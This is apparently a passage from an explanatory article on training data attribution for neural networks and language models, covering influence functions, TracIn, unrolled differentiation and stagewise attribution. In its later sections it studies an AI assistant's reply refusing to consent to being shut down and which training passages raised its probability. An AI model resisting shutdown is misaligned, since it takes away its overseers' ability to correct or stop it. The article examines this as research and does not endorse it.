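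That is good evidence that the scores can help people clean data, but weaker evidence that they explain the model's behavior. A wrong label conflicts with the rest of the data, so people may be able to detect it from the finished model without knowing how the model would have turned out without that example. The experiment also compared the method only with random checking, whereas Koh and Liang had also compared it with sorting by loss.

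Whether the reply succeeds therefore depends on how the scores are used. A ranking that finds errors more often than chance is enough for deciding which labels to check. The claim that a model resists shutdown *because* it was trained on certain stories needs more evidence, since a high score shows only that the finished model's response is sensitive to the stories' weight in the training objective.

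### How random seeds hide the effect of one example

Some of the disagreement may come from the retraining rather than the scores. Training normally begins with random parameters and presents the data in random batches. A *random seed* determines both, and two runs on the same data with different seeds usually produce different models. The difference between a model trained with an example and one trained without it therefore includes the effects of both the seed and the example.

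Suppose, for example, that the query's loss has a standard deviation of 0.05 across seeds, and that the change in its average loss from deleting a training example has a standard deviation of 0.01 across examples. If we retrain once for each deleted example, with a new seed each time, even a method that predicts every average change perfectly has an expected correlation of only about 0.20 with the measured changes. Averaging 25 retrained models per example raises the expected correlation to 0.71, and averaging 100 raises it to 0.89.

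In a large dataset, one example may have a much smaller effect than this. If deleting it changes the average loss by 0.001, we would need about 20,000 runs with the example and 20,000 without it to reduce the standard error of the difference to 0.0005.

Fixing the seed only partly solves the problem, because the effect could be different with another starting point or order of batches. Removing a large group of examples produces a bigger effect than removing one, which is one reason tests based on random subsets are more practical than leave-one-out retraining. But the effect of removing a group can differ from what its members' individual effects would suggest, so a successful test on groups doesn't show that the individual scores are right.

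### Attribution over many training runs

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* accounts for this randomness by treating a dataset as determining a probability distribution over models, from which each training run draws one sample. An example's *distributional influence* is the difference between the distribution of the measured quantity when the example is in the training data and the distribution when it isn't.

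The definition does not specify how to measure that difference. The simplest measure is the change in the mean. Another is the change in variance, which shows whether an example makes results vary more or less across training runs. A third is the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, so it captures changes in shape as well as in the mean.

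These measures can pick out different examples. In a regression with one input variable, the researchers found that removing one data point shifted the mean prediction most, while removing its neighbour produced the largest Wasserstein distance. Removing the neighbour changed the mean only modestly but made the predictions vary far more between runs. Measuring only the mean would have missed this increase in variation. The linear datamodelling score has the same limitation, because it measures how well a method predicts changes in the mean.

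Estimating distributional influence does not require retraining for every deletion:

1. Train several models on the full data with different seeds.
2. For each model, estimate how deleting the example would shift the measured quantity.
3. Compare the original values with the shifted ones.

The method can predict a change in variance because the shift can differ from model to model. In one test, the researchers used influence functions to find MNIST images whose removal would make a small network's results less variable while hardly changing their mean. Retraining confirmed the prediction. In another, they removed a fixed subset from the concrete data and estimated the shifts with *unrolled differentiation*, which follows the derivative through every training step. The predicted distribution was closer than the original to that of the retrained models, in both mean and Wasserstein distance.

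On this view, leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". A method that correlates poorly with individual retrained models can still be right about their distribution. The researchers report that common attribution methods could approximate the leave-one-out distribution well.

#### What the theorem proves

The main theorem connects influence functions to unrolled differentiation. Let r be the rate at which the current parameters would change if example z had slightly more weight throughout training. When each step uses all the data, r follows the rule

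r ← r − η [H r + ∇L(z, θ)]

where η is the step size, and the Hessian H and the gradient are those at the current parameters. Once training has settled at θ₀, r stops changing only when H r = −∇L(z, θ₀). If H is invertible, that gives r = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ₀), the influence function.

We can see this in the model that estimates the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10. If θ starts at 0 and η is 0.5, the response to extra weight on the 10 is 5 after one step, 6.5 after two and 6.75 after three. It then falls towards 6, the value given by the influence formula. The formula is therefore correct once the run has converged, but can be wrong if training stops early.

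For training with random batches, the theorem shows that r converges to the influence function plus an unspecified component along the flat directions of the loss. That component can depend on the path that training took. The proof doesn't require a convex loss or a unique minimum, but it makes several other assumptions:

- The losses are smooth, and the parameters and r stay bounded.
- The step size shrinks towards zero, but slowly enough that training can still travel any distance.
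- Training ends at a local minimum. At a saddle point, where the loss curves downwards in some direction, r would grow without limit.
- The training example's gradient has no component along a flat direction at the minimum.
- Curvatures at the minima are either exactly zero or above some fixed positive value.
- Training that starts near a minimum converges to one quickly enough.

These assumptions are much weaker than convexity, but real networks may not come close to the theorem's limit. Along a direction with curvature κ, the gap between r and the influence function takes roughly 1/(ηκ) steps to shrink by a factor of 2.7, where η is the step size. With a curvature of 0.0001 and a step size of 0.1, that is 100,000 steps, and many of a network's curvatures tend to be near zero. Schioppa and colleagues' ResNet had negative curvature, so it was not even at a local minimum.

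The researchers tested the theorem on a small network trained on the concrete data. The correlation between influence functions' predictions and those of unrolled differentiation rose to about 0.9 late in training, and was higher with smaller step sizes. The gradient of the measured quantity had almost no component along flat directions, so the part of r that influence functions miss made little difference. This supports the theorem when training runs for long enough, but the network was far smaller than the ones people most want to use influence functions on.

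Another theorem treats training as sampling parameters from an idealized distribution, where each set of parameters has probability proportional to exp(−β × loss). As β grows, the probability concentrates on the global minima. The theorem shows that when one example's weight changes slightly, shifting each sampled set of parameters by its influence function approximates the new distribution as well as any small shift can. It assumes that the example's loss is the same at every global minimum.

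#### Where noise cannot be the explanation

Both theorems describe small changes in an example's weight, so they don't guarantee that influence functions will predict the effect of removing an example completely. In the model with inputs A and B, suppose each run starts with a different random value of w₂. With B in the data, every run ends at w₂ = 1. Without B, w₂ keeps its starting value, so the results vary across runs. The influence function is zero for every run, so it predicts no change in the distribution of results. Averaging over more seeds would make this error clearer instead of removing it.

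Noise is therefore a good explanation for some low correlations, but not all. Training more models for each deletion can distinguish the two cases. If noise causes the disagreement, the correlation should rise as the averages become more precise. If it levels off well below 1, the scores are failing to predict the effect of removal.

The distributional view explains what a dataset tends to produce on average across training runs, but someone investigating a deployed model usually wants to know about that particular model. A large language model may have only one full training run to study. Influence functions can estimate how that run's result would shift if the training data changed, but not whether another run on the same data would have depended on the same examples.

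## How influence changes during training

Influence functions don't account for when an example was used in training. But if a network learns in stages, an example might be necessary early on and later stop helping or even harm performance. Detecting such changes requires methods that track an example's effect throughout training.

### TracIn

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, a prominent method of this kind. Its idealized form assumes that each training step uses one example. The influence of example z is the total fall in the query's loss over all the steps that use z. The influences of all the examples therefore add up to the total fall in the query's loss over training.

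Idealized TracIn measures something different from the effect of deletion. In the earlier model, which learns w₁ for input A and w₂ for input B, the influence function gives B zero influence on the model's answer to B once the model fits B exactly. With a loss of ½(w₂ − 1)², idealized TracIn gives B an influence of ½ on that answer, which is the full drop in loss. Garima and colleagues make a similar point about duplicates. Two copies of an example may matter a great deal together, yet deleting one may change nothing because the other remains. TracIn instead gives each copy a share of the influence.

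The idealized form requires someone to choose the query before training starts. To avoid this, TracIn approximates the fall at each step by the step size times the dot product of the two gradients. On a digit classifier with 240,000 parameters, this approximation had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes in loss at individual steps. The practical version then replaces the thousands of steps with a few saved checkpoints:

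TracIn(z, q) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇L(q, θᵢ) · ∇L(z, θᵢ)

Here θᵢ are the parameters at checkpoint i and ηᵢ is the step size. The method adds up gradient similarity over checkpoints, so it needs no Hessian. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimates less accurate. On the digit classifier, a single mid-training checkpoint matched the step-by-step scores better than the final checkpoint did, because the gradients had become small by the end.

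Garima and colleagues also trained an image network on CIFAR-10 after changing a tenth of the labels, then ranked the images by how much each influenced its own loss. The first 20% of TracIn's ranking contained over 80% of the mislabelled images, while influence functions found less than half. However, both methods covered only the network's last layer, so this did not test influence functions in full.

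In that experiment, the ranking from the 30th checkpoint found more mislabelled deer and frogs, while the one from the 150th found more mislabelled trucks. Garima and colleagues think this is because the network learns different classes at different times.

### The term that TracIn omits

TracIn's gradient products describe how each training step changed the query's loss. Their sum may not accurately predict what that loss would have been if the training example z had carried a different weight, because changing an early step changes the parameters at which all later gradients are computed.

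Schioppa and colleagues derived the complete expression. Let rₜ be the rate at which the parameters after t steps change when z has slightly more weight. Then

r_T = −Σₜ ηₜ ∇L(z, θₜ) − Σₜ ηₜ Hₜ rₜ

where both sums run over the steps before T, and Hₜ is the Hessian of the training loss at step t. This is the step-by-step rule from the previous section, written as a sum. TracIn has the first part but not the second, which records how earlier changes affect later steps.

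The model that predicts the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 shows how much this matters. We start training at θ = 0 with a step size of 0.5 and give the 10 slightly more weight throughout.

| Steps of training | First sum only | Full recursion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 9 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 6.75 |
| 10 | 34.0 | 6.03 |

The full recursion settles at 6, as before, but the first sum keeps growing by about 3 per step because it omits the effect of later steps, which pull θ back towards the minimum.

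The order of the steps is also lost, since a sum is the same in any order. Suppose the 10 has extra weight only at the first step. That shifts θ at a rate of 5, but each later step halves the shift, so only 0.01 is left after ten steps. Extra weight only at the tenth step produces a shift of 3.0. The first sum gives 5 for the first step and 3.0 for the tenth, so it ranks the first step higher even though later training has almost undone its effect.

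In general, each step multiplies an existing shift along a direction of curvature κ by 1 − ηκ. Positive curvature usually shrinks the shift, as it does here, while negative curvature makes it grow. If ηκ is −0.1, for example, the shift becomes ten times larger in about 24 steps. TracIn can therefore overestimate the effect of an early change or badly underestimate it.

### How far two runs drift apart

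Schioppa and colleagues also proved a limit on how far extra weight can move the parameters. The two runs start from the same parameters and use the same batches, but in one of them an example has extra weight ε. If S is the sum of all the step sizes so far, the distance between their parameters is at most

C ε S (1 + exp(2AS))

The constant C limits how much the extra weight changes the gradient, and A limits how fast the loss and its gradient can change as the parameters move. The exponential makes the bound very loose for long runs. With A = 1, raising S from 1 to 5 makes the bound about 13,000 times larger.

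An upper bound doesn't show that real networks drift this far, so Schioppa and colleagues measured the distance. They fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to classify the sentiment of sentences, and trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10. From a checkpoint partway through training, they continued with extra weight on 16 examples and compared the parameters with those of an unchanged run. They fixed the batch order and all other sources of randomness, so random variation cannot explain the difference.

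At a constant learning rate, TracIn's formula implies that the distance grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. The measured distance instead grew exponentially, quickly at first and then more slowly. In the slower phase, BERT's log distance was roughly linear in S (R² of at least 0.9), with a slope between 30 and 130 depending on ε. A first-order estimate assumes that the distance is proportional to ε, which would make the slope the same for every ε.

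Schioppa and colleagues conclude that the first-order assumption breaks down as training goes on. But for a run of any fixed length, their bound is proportional to ε, so it does not rule out an accurate derivative. The range of example weights over which that derivative is useful can shrink, and because deleting an example changes its weight by a fixed amount, the deletion may fall outside that range in a long enough run.

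### Predictions that fade

If two runs drift apart exponentially, influence scores from one checkpoint should become worse at predicting changes in loss as training continues. To test this, Schioppa and colleagues took a checkpoint and calculated the influence of 32 training examples on 16 test examples. They then continued training from the checkpoint 32 times, each time reducing the weight of a different training example by 1/100. After every step, they correlated the 512 scores with the measured changes in loss. They repeated the experiment nine times with different examples.

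For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps, then fell quickly and fluctuated around zero. For the ResNet, TracIn's correlation peaked at only about 0.3 and faded more slowly. BERT's scores also faded more slowly when plain stochastic gradient descent replaced Adam, its original optimizer. Using three checkpoints for TracIn instead of one did not help.

These changes in weight were large. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so each normally supplies 1/50,000 of the average loss. Subtracting 1/100 at every step is about 500 times as strong as deleting the image. A stronger change is easier to measure, but the first-order approximation should also fail sooner, so the predictions might have stayed accurate for longer with a change the size of a real deletion. The experiment is still good evidence that a score is accurate for only a limited time, but weaker evidence about how long that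 time is for a single deletion.

Schioppa and colleagues argue that influence scores should therefore be used only over short periods of further training, where they can predict the effect. They tried this on test examples that the models had misclassified. For each one, they found the 50 training examples that most supported the wrong prediction, relabeled them with the test example's correct label, and fine-tuned the model on them for up to 50 steps. As an alternative, they fine-tuned on the 50 examples that most opposed the wrong prediction, with their labels unchanged. As a baseline, they relabeled random training examples whose label matched the wrong prediction.

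With BERT, both methods corrected far more errors than the baseline. With the ResNet, relabelling raised the success rate by only 2% on average and needed 6% fewer steps. Fine-tuning the ResNet on opposing images did not work, because CIFAR-10 has ten classes and only 54% of those images had the label the model needed to learn. Relabelling an example to suit one query may also teach the model something false. Success therefore shows that the scores can be used to steer a model, but does not show that the original examples caused its error.

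### Differentiating through the whole run

Unrolled differentiation restores the missing term. If training uses z at step k, the method takes the change z made to the parameters at that step and multiplies it by I − ηₜHₜ for every later step t. It doesn't assume that training has converged, and it distinguishes an early use of an example from a late one.

Working backwards through a training run requires the parameters from every step, which take up an enormous amount of memory for a large model. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) knew of no case where the exact calculation had been applied to a model with more than 300,000 parameters. Their method, SOURCE, makes the calculation practical by dividing the run into a few segments. Within each segment, it treats the average gradient, average curvature and step size as constant,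 and the random variation at different steps as independent.

For a segment of K steps with step size η, the effect of an example along a direction of curvature κ is then its average gradient multiplied by

(1 − exp(−ηKκ)) / κ

An ordinary influence function multiplies by 1/κ instead. A change made before the segment also shrinks by a factor of exp(−ηKκ) during the segment. The table gives the values for 100 steps with a step size of 0.1.

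| Curvature κ | Ordinary formula, 1/κ | SOURCE, one segment | Ordinary formula with damping 0.1 | Share of an earlier change that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.00005 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.32 | 5.00 | 0.37 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 9.95 | 9.90 | 0.99 |

The third and fourth columns are close because a single segment behaves like damping of 1/(ηK). This gives damping a meaning it otherwise lacks, as a reflection of training time. In a direction where the loss is nearly flat, an example can move the parameters only as far as the training time allows, so the right amount of damping depends on that time.

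The last column shows what happens when a model trains on one dataset and then on another. The second stage erases the first stage's effects along directions where the loss curves sharply and leaves them almost intact along flat ones. An ordinary influence function can't represent this because it treats both datasets as one and assumes the final parameters are optimal for the combined data, although the model may have forgotten part of what it learned from the first.

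Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE on models with up to 120 million parameters, using six checkpoints. They report that it predicted the results of retraining without groups of examples better than existing methods did, especially for models that had not converged or had trained in stages. Its compute is proportional to the number of checkpoints, so using six takes six times as much as an EK-FAC influence function. A faster version averages the parameters within each segment of training, so its compute depends on the number of segments instead.

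SOURCE uses EK-FAC's approximation to the Gauss-Newton matrix, which has no negative curvature, so the factor exp(−ηKκ) can never exceed 1. In SOURCE's calculation, an early change can therefore persist or fade, but it can't grow. If the exponential divergence measured in BERT and the ResNet is typical, SOURCE leaves out part of how training amplifies small differences.

Ilyas and Engstrom's MAGIC avoids SOURCE's averaging by differentiating through the actual training run. One backward pass computes the influence of every training example on a single query, but each new query needs another pass, and each pass must store or recompute the model's intermediate parameters.

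MAGIC and SOURCE also differ in which runs they describe. MAGIC computes a derivative for one run, so it predicts the result of repeating that run with the same initial parameters and data order but without some of the examples. SOURCE estimates an average over possible batch orders from a given starting point, and its scores can also be averaged over several starting points. MAGIC suits an investigation of one deployed model, though its results may not carry over to another seed.

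### Where the errors come from

Differentiating through training removes the assumption of convergence, but the result is still a first-order estimate of a complicated process. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the error this introduces in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*. For each training example they tested, they removed it from one training step, kept everything else about the run the same, and recorded the change in final loss, so seed noise had almost no effect. This test is narrower than deleting the example from the dataset, since an example used in three epochs stays in the other two.

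Deng and colleagues found that much of the error came from a mismatch between the formula and the optimizer. The established method, SGD-influence, treats training as plain stochastic gradient descent. Most modern models train with AdamW, which keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient and uses both to set the size of its steps. Removing an example changes those averages, which affects later steps. They derived a version that tracks the parameters and both averages together and takes about three times as much computation. The table gives each method's rank correlation with the measured effects, for the highest and lowest learning rates in their main comparison.

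| Model and data | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion), instructions | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

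Matching the optimizer helped in every case. Deng and colleagues report the gains as percentages. The largest, 500%, is an improvement from 0.015 to 0.090, and both values are close to zero.

Once the optimizer matched, almost all the remaining error came from the first-order estimate of how the parameters would change. This error grew with the learning rate and with the number of steps between the removal and the end of training, the two factors that make up S in Schioppa and colleagues' bound. Near the end of training, the method ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly, even at the highest of these learning rates.

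The low correlations are more worrying because the runs were so short. Fine-tuning Llama on 512 examples in batches of eight takes only 64 steps, yet the correlation at the highest learning rate was only 0.28. The high correlations on MNIST came from networks that can hardly have changed. They trained for fewer than 100 steps, and AdamW typically moves a parameter by no more than about the learning rate per step, so at a rate of 0.00001 most parameters could move by only about 0.001. Pretraining a large model takes far more steps, and these results give no reason to expect a first-order estimate to stay accurate over that many steps at an ordinary learning rate.

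Deng and colleagues offer two ways to work within these limits. The first is to estimate the error for each example, which requires no retraining. On the MNIST networks, these estimates had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true size of the error. The second is to look only a few steps ahead. When they used influence to choose which examples a model should train on next, the best horizon on MNIST was 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. Choosing data this way during training worked at least as well as scoring it over a completed run.

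### Influence that changes sign

Adding up an example's effects still produces a single number. Lee and colleagues argue that it is also worth studying how influence changes over time, because this can show when a model learned something and which data mattered then. They call this approach *stagewise data attribution*.

Their argument starts from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models whose loss has flat directions. In this theory, the most probable region of parameter space given n data points is the one that minimizes n times its loss plus log n times a measure of its complexity. With little data, a simple solution that fits poorly can be the most probable. Since n grows faster than log n, a more complex solution with a lower loss can become more probable as the amount of data increases. Lee and colleagues call such regions *phases* and expect an abrupt switch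 between them.

They measure influence with the Bayesian influence function, the covariance between the losses on the training example z and the query q over parameters near the model. Suppose those parameters are split between phases U and V, with probabilities π_U and π_V. The covariance then has two parts:

Cov(L(z), L(q)) = average covariance within each phase + π_U π_V (ΔL(z)) (ΔL(q))

ΔL(z) is the difference between the average loss on z in phase U and in phase V, and ΔL(q) is the same difference for the query. The second part is the *between-phase* influence. It is positive if the new phase is better for both examples or worse for both, and negative if the phase helps one and hurts the other.

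Suppose the covariance within each phase is −0.1, and moving to the new phase lowers the loss on z by 1 and on q by 2. Before the switch, the influence is −0.1. When the phases are equally probable, the second part adds ½ × ½ × 1 × 2 = 0.5, so the influence rises to 0.4. After the switch, it returns to −0.1. Someone who measured only at the end would conclude that z was slightly harmful to q, even though the losses on both fell together during the switch.

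Lee and colleagues therefore predict that influence can peak and change sign during a transition, and that the peak is highest for the examples on which the two phases disagree most. The sign may change permanently if the within-phase part of the influence also differs between U and V.

The theory concerns an idealized Bayesian learner that gradually receives more data, whereas real training adjusts one set of parameters to reduce the loss. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the connection between the two is an open problem. In practice, the sampler also stays close to one checkpoint, so it may not reach both phases.

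#### Animals, plants and dogs

They tested the predictions on the two-layer linear network described earlier, which learns the features of eight objects. The objects form a hierarchy. Animals differ from plants, mammals differ from birds, and dogs differ from cats. Such a network learns broad distinctions first, and there is an exact formula for the strength g with which it has learned a distinction by time t:

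g(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/g₀)

Here s is the strength of the distinction in the data, g₀ is the network's small initial value and τ sets the speed of learning. The curve is S-shaped. If g₀ is 0.001, a distinction of strength 2 is half learned at about 1.9τ and one of strength 1 at about 3.5τ. The distinction between animals and plants accounts for more of the pattern in the data than the one between dogs and cats, so the network learns it sooner.

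The dog's influence on other objects changed as the network learned finer distinctions. While the network was learning to tell animals from plants, extra weight on the dog helped the network learn about the sparrow but hurt its learning about the pine. When the network moved on to telling mammals from birds, the extra weight began to hurt its learning about the sparrow. The extra weight helped with the cat for longer, and became harmful only when the network began to tell the cat from the dog. Harmful influence peaked when the network's internal representations of the dog and the other object separated.

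Lee and colleagues checked these results by retraining the network without the dog and recording the difference in loss on every other object throughout training. The pattern was similar. They had chosen the sampler settings whose results correlated most strongly with retraining, which partly explains the close match. A separate calculation from the exact learning curves gave the same pattern, and is better evidence because it has no sampler to tune.

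They also removed the dog for only 100 epochs at a time, at different points in a 10,000-epoch run. Removing it around epoch 3,000 harmed learning about the cat most, and removing it around epoch 6,000 helped most. Both times matched the extremes of the influence curve. For the sparrow, the critical period came earlier. They summed the differences in loss only over the 100 epochs when the dog was absent, so the test confirms when the dog mattered but not whether a brief absence had a lasting effect.

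#### Language models

Lee and colleagues next applied the method to saved checkpoints of Pythia-14M. They sorted tokens into classes, such as opening brackets, closing brackets and tokens that complete a repeated pattern, then averaged the influence between classes. Influence among the repeated-pattern tokens rose from about training step 128 to about step 30,000, then fell. Earlier research had found that induction circuits in the Pythia models develop and weaken on a similar schedule. The influence between opening and closing brackets was helpful very early in training but soon became harmful, as the model learned to tell them apart.

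The public checkpoints were too far apart to show the transition in detail, so Lee and colleagues trained their own copy and saved it every 100 steps. They measured influence on sequences of random tokens in which the second half repeated the first. Influence between repeated tokens in different sequences rose suddenly, at about the time certain attention heads began to act as induction heads. Influence between tokens in the unrepeated halves stayed low. This link is a correlation, and it could arise because the model's losses on all repeated tokens start to fall together.

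An experiment that altered training is more convincing. Lee and colleagues trained a small, 3-million-parameter transformer for 15,000 steps. In separate runs, they multiplied the loss on repeated-pattern tokens by four during a single 500-step window. Every run had the same starting parameters and data order.

| Window of extra weight | Effect on induction heads |
|---|---|
| None | Formed at about step 7,000 |
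| Steps 0–500 and 1,000–1,500 | Delayed, or failed to form stably |
| Steps 2,000–2,500 | Much the same as with no extra weight |
| Steps 4,000–4,500 and 5,000–5,500 | Formed sooner, as early as step 5,000 |

Influence among repeated-pattern tokens in the unaltered run had predicted this order. It was low early on, when extra weight did harm, and was rising quickly by the time extra weight helped. The same kind of data, with the same extra weight, could therefore speed up the formation of a circuit or prevent it, depending on the stage of training. Each window had only one run, and all runs shared one starting point, so we can't tell how much the exact timing would vary with another seed.

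### What a score from the final checkpoint can miss

By the end of training, the linear network fits all eight objects exactly, so every influence score on their losses is zero. Nothing in the final checkpoint shows that training on the dog first lowered the loss on the sparrow and later raised it. Large language models don't fit their data this closely, but the same can happen for any query the model has fully learned.

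Adding up an example's influence over the whole training run can also hide how that influence changed. Lee and colleagues point out that methods such as TracIn and SOURCE may add an example's early help to its later harm and get a total near zero. That total may correctly estimate the overall effect, but it would suggest that the example had never mattered. TracIn already calculates a separate term for each checkpoint, so researchers can avoid this problem by reporting the terms separately.

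The experiments on induction heads show that the effect of data on a circuit depends on timing, which bears on the earlier worry that documents might help create a circuit and then become unnecessary. They don't show that scores from the final checkpoint would fail to identify the responsible documents, because Lee and colleagues did not remove any documents and compare the result with their final scores. Testing that would require retraining without the documents that had the most influence while the circuit was forming. Outside researchers can't even identify those documents this way if only the model's final parameters are released, since the method needs checkpoints from when the circuit was forming.

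## What influence scores have shown about language models

Researchers who apply influence functions to large language models usually score part of the training text against a query and read the highest-ranked passages, without retraining the model to check those passages' influence. Their findings depend on which passages they scored, which parameters they included and how they adjusted the scores, so any of these choices could have helped produce the patterns they report.

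Grosse and colleagues were the first to compute influence scores for language models at scale. Earlier applications had used models of up to about 300 million parameters, whereas their four models had 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion. Some of their queries were plain sentences to complete, and many others were replies written by an AI assistant built on a larger model than any of the four.

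### How Grosse and colleagues searched the training text

The researchers first narrowed the text with TF-IDF, a standard search formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the query, giving rare words more weight. For each query they kept the 10,000 best matches and calculated influence only for those. This took little compute, but a passage expressing the same idea in different words could not be selected. In a talk, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Grosse called the approach unworkable for that reason.

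They then searched unfiltered text. A training passage's gradient is the same for every query, so one pass through the text can serve many queries if all the query gradients fit in memory. Compressing these gradients made room for about 50 queries, with almost no change in the scores. To decide how much text to scan, they estimated how many random passages it would take to find ten as influential as the ten best from the TF-IDF list. The estimate was about 5 million for most queries, and they scanned at least 10 million, each 512 tokens long. They included only the multilayer perceptron layers in the scores and focused on passages with positive scores.

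Some of the top passages looked irrelevant, and their influence tended to come from very few tokens. Grosse and colleagues measured this by dividing the square root of the sum of the tokens' squared influences by the sum of their absolute influences. If k tokens contribute equally and the rest contribute nothing, the ratio is 1/√k. They treated passages with a ratio above 2/3 as spurious, which in this simple case means one or two tokens supply all the influence. They left open whether such passages reflect an error in the algorithm or real influence. If the influence is real, filtering out these passages hides cases where a single word matters and makes the remaining list look more thematic than it should.

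### How widely influence is spread

The scores suggested that a reply depends on many training passages, but on some much more than others. The top 500 scores out of 5 million passages usually followed a power law, in which very high values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query.

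No single passage had much influence, however. Grosse and colleagues interpret a score of 1 to mean that one more copy of the passage would raise the log-probability of the completion by 1, multiplying its probability by about 2.7. For the eight queries they plotted with the largest model, no passage reached 1, and few exceeded 0.1, a rise in probability of about 11%. They concluded that typical replies don't come from memorizing a few passages. They also compared many of the assistant's replies with the TF-IDF matches, where copying should be easiest to spot, and found no clear copying apart from famous quotations.

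Low influence scores are weaker evidence against memorization than they seem. Grosse and colleagues searched the unfiltered training text for six famous passages that the assistant could complete, and the top results always contained the quoted words. But for the opening sentence of *Anna Karenina*, the top result scored only 0.009. When a sentence appears many times in the training text, each copy has little effect on the model's ability to predict it, and another copy adds little once the model already predicts it confidently. The content of the top passages is therefore better evidence about copying than their scores.

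The percentages also depend on leaving out negative scores. If many passages push the probability up or down roughly at random, most of their effects cancel, but a total of positive scores counts only the upward pushes. Grosse and colleagues suspect that their figures understate how concentrated influence is. Searching only part of the corpus could also make influence look less concentrated, because the few highest-scoring passages may lie in the unsearched part.

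### Larger models and more abstract matches

The most consistent pattern was that the top passages tended to share words with the query in the smallest model, but its subject or method in the largest. The table describes one passage for each model, with its influence score.

| Query | 810 million parameters | 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant rejects a deal to trade harmlessness for helpfulness | Comment on parody containing "a race to the bottom" (0.681) | Article on designing safe goals for AI agents (0.126) |
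| Joke answer naming Justin Bieber as Canada's prime minister | Post about the band Nickelback (2.570) | Political satire about Brexit (0.096) |
| Word problem about selling clips | Legal text about clips on an elevator (0.411) | Worked sum about numbers of friends (0.081) |
| Binary search code with meaningless variable names | Text repeating the letters A, B and C (0.149) | Binary search written in Java (0.015) |
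| Inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index | Economics text naming the index (0.122) | Economics text naming the index (0.055) |

Grosse and colleagues chose these passages as illustrations and did not always pick the top one. The large model's passage ranked second for the clips problem and third for the binary search. The evidence for the Bieber joke is broader, covering the top 50 passages for each model. All of the small model's passages contained keywords from the query, while the large model's were satire, fake news and parody. Simple facts were an exception to the trend, since even the smallest model's top passages often contained the answer.

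Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* treats thematic matches as a sign that a model has learned more abstract concepts and is not splicing together pieces of its training text.

Numerical error is an unlikely cause of the trend, because a coarser approximation of the curvature would be more likely to bring up irrelevant passages than relevant ones. Grosse and colleagues did use a coarser approximation for the largest models, and they checked EK-FAC against the PBRF only on small networks and the 810-million-parameter model.

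A more serious concern is that the smallest model would probably never have produced most of the assistant's replies itself. The easiest way to make such a reply more likely may be to raise the probability of its rare words. The score of 2.570 fits this explanation. It implies that one post about Nickelback would make the Bieber joke, which mentions the band, 13 times as likely, and most of that influence came from words the two texts share. The comparison therefore shows how models of different sizes would learn the same reply, but is weaker evidence of where each model's own replies come from.

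Influence across languages was also stronger in larger models. Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential English passages for the shutdown reply and for a simple query about water. They then translated both queries into Korean and Turkish and scored the same passages again. In the smallest model, the passages had almost no influence on the translations. In the talk, Grosse said that for the shutdown reply, influence in the largest model was as strong across languages as within English.

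This result partly follows from the trend towards abstraction. Passages that scored highly in the small model because they contained words such as "continue" and "existing" had no matching words in Korean. The test also started from each model's highest-scoring English passages for the English query, so it may have missed passages for the small model that depended less on wording and would have remained influential after translation.

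### What the shutdown passages establish

A list of influential passages can leave much unexplained, as it does for the assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For the 810-million-parameter model, the 20 most influential passages all shared short strings of words with the query. One described Anglican churches in colonial America that had grown used to "existing under their own authority", and another an Israeli government with no right to "continue existing". The 52-billion-parameter model's list began with the lonely ship's computer, Hal, and the man stranded in the desert.

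*Influence functions*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives two explanations that such a search might help distinguish. The model may have learned that avoiding shutdown is a good strategy for pursuing almost any goal, or its training text may simply have contained many AIs asking not to be shut down. Neither explanation fits the top two passages well. In the excerpt, Hal asks why the crew must leave but does not resist shutdown. The man in the desert is trying to survive, but he is not an AI and his survival serves no further goal. If the shared theme of survival is what matters, stories about people influenced the reply more than either explanation implies.

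The passage may instead rank first because it shows a machine talking politely about what it enjoys, and Hal's loneliness may add nothing to the score. A passage can score highly by making any part of the five-sentence reply more likely. The excerpt opens with a line about enjoying work with human beings, and the assistant's reply has a sentence about enjoying living and learning.

Grosse and colleagues can divide a score among a passage's tokens, but this doesn't settle the question. The gradient at each token also contains information from the rest of the passage, and they could learn little from whether individual tokens had positive or negative influence. A more direct test would be to rewrite the scene so that Hal is happy to be left behind, then score the new version.

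The scores apply to the model before fine-tuning, so Grosse and colleagues take them to explain why the model could produce the reply, not why the fine-tuned assistant produced it rather than another.

### Layers and role-play

EK-FAC treats each layer separately, so an influence score is the sum of the layers' contributions. Grosse and colleagues averaged these contributions over 25,000 scores from the largest model, using the top 500 passages for each of 50 queries, and found that the lower, middle and upper layers contributed about equally. The split varied between queries. Most of the influence on quotations and simple facts came from the upper layers, while most of the influence on mathematics, programming and translation came from the middle layers.

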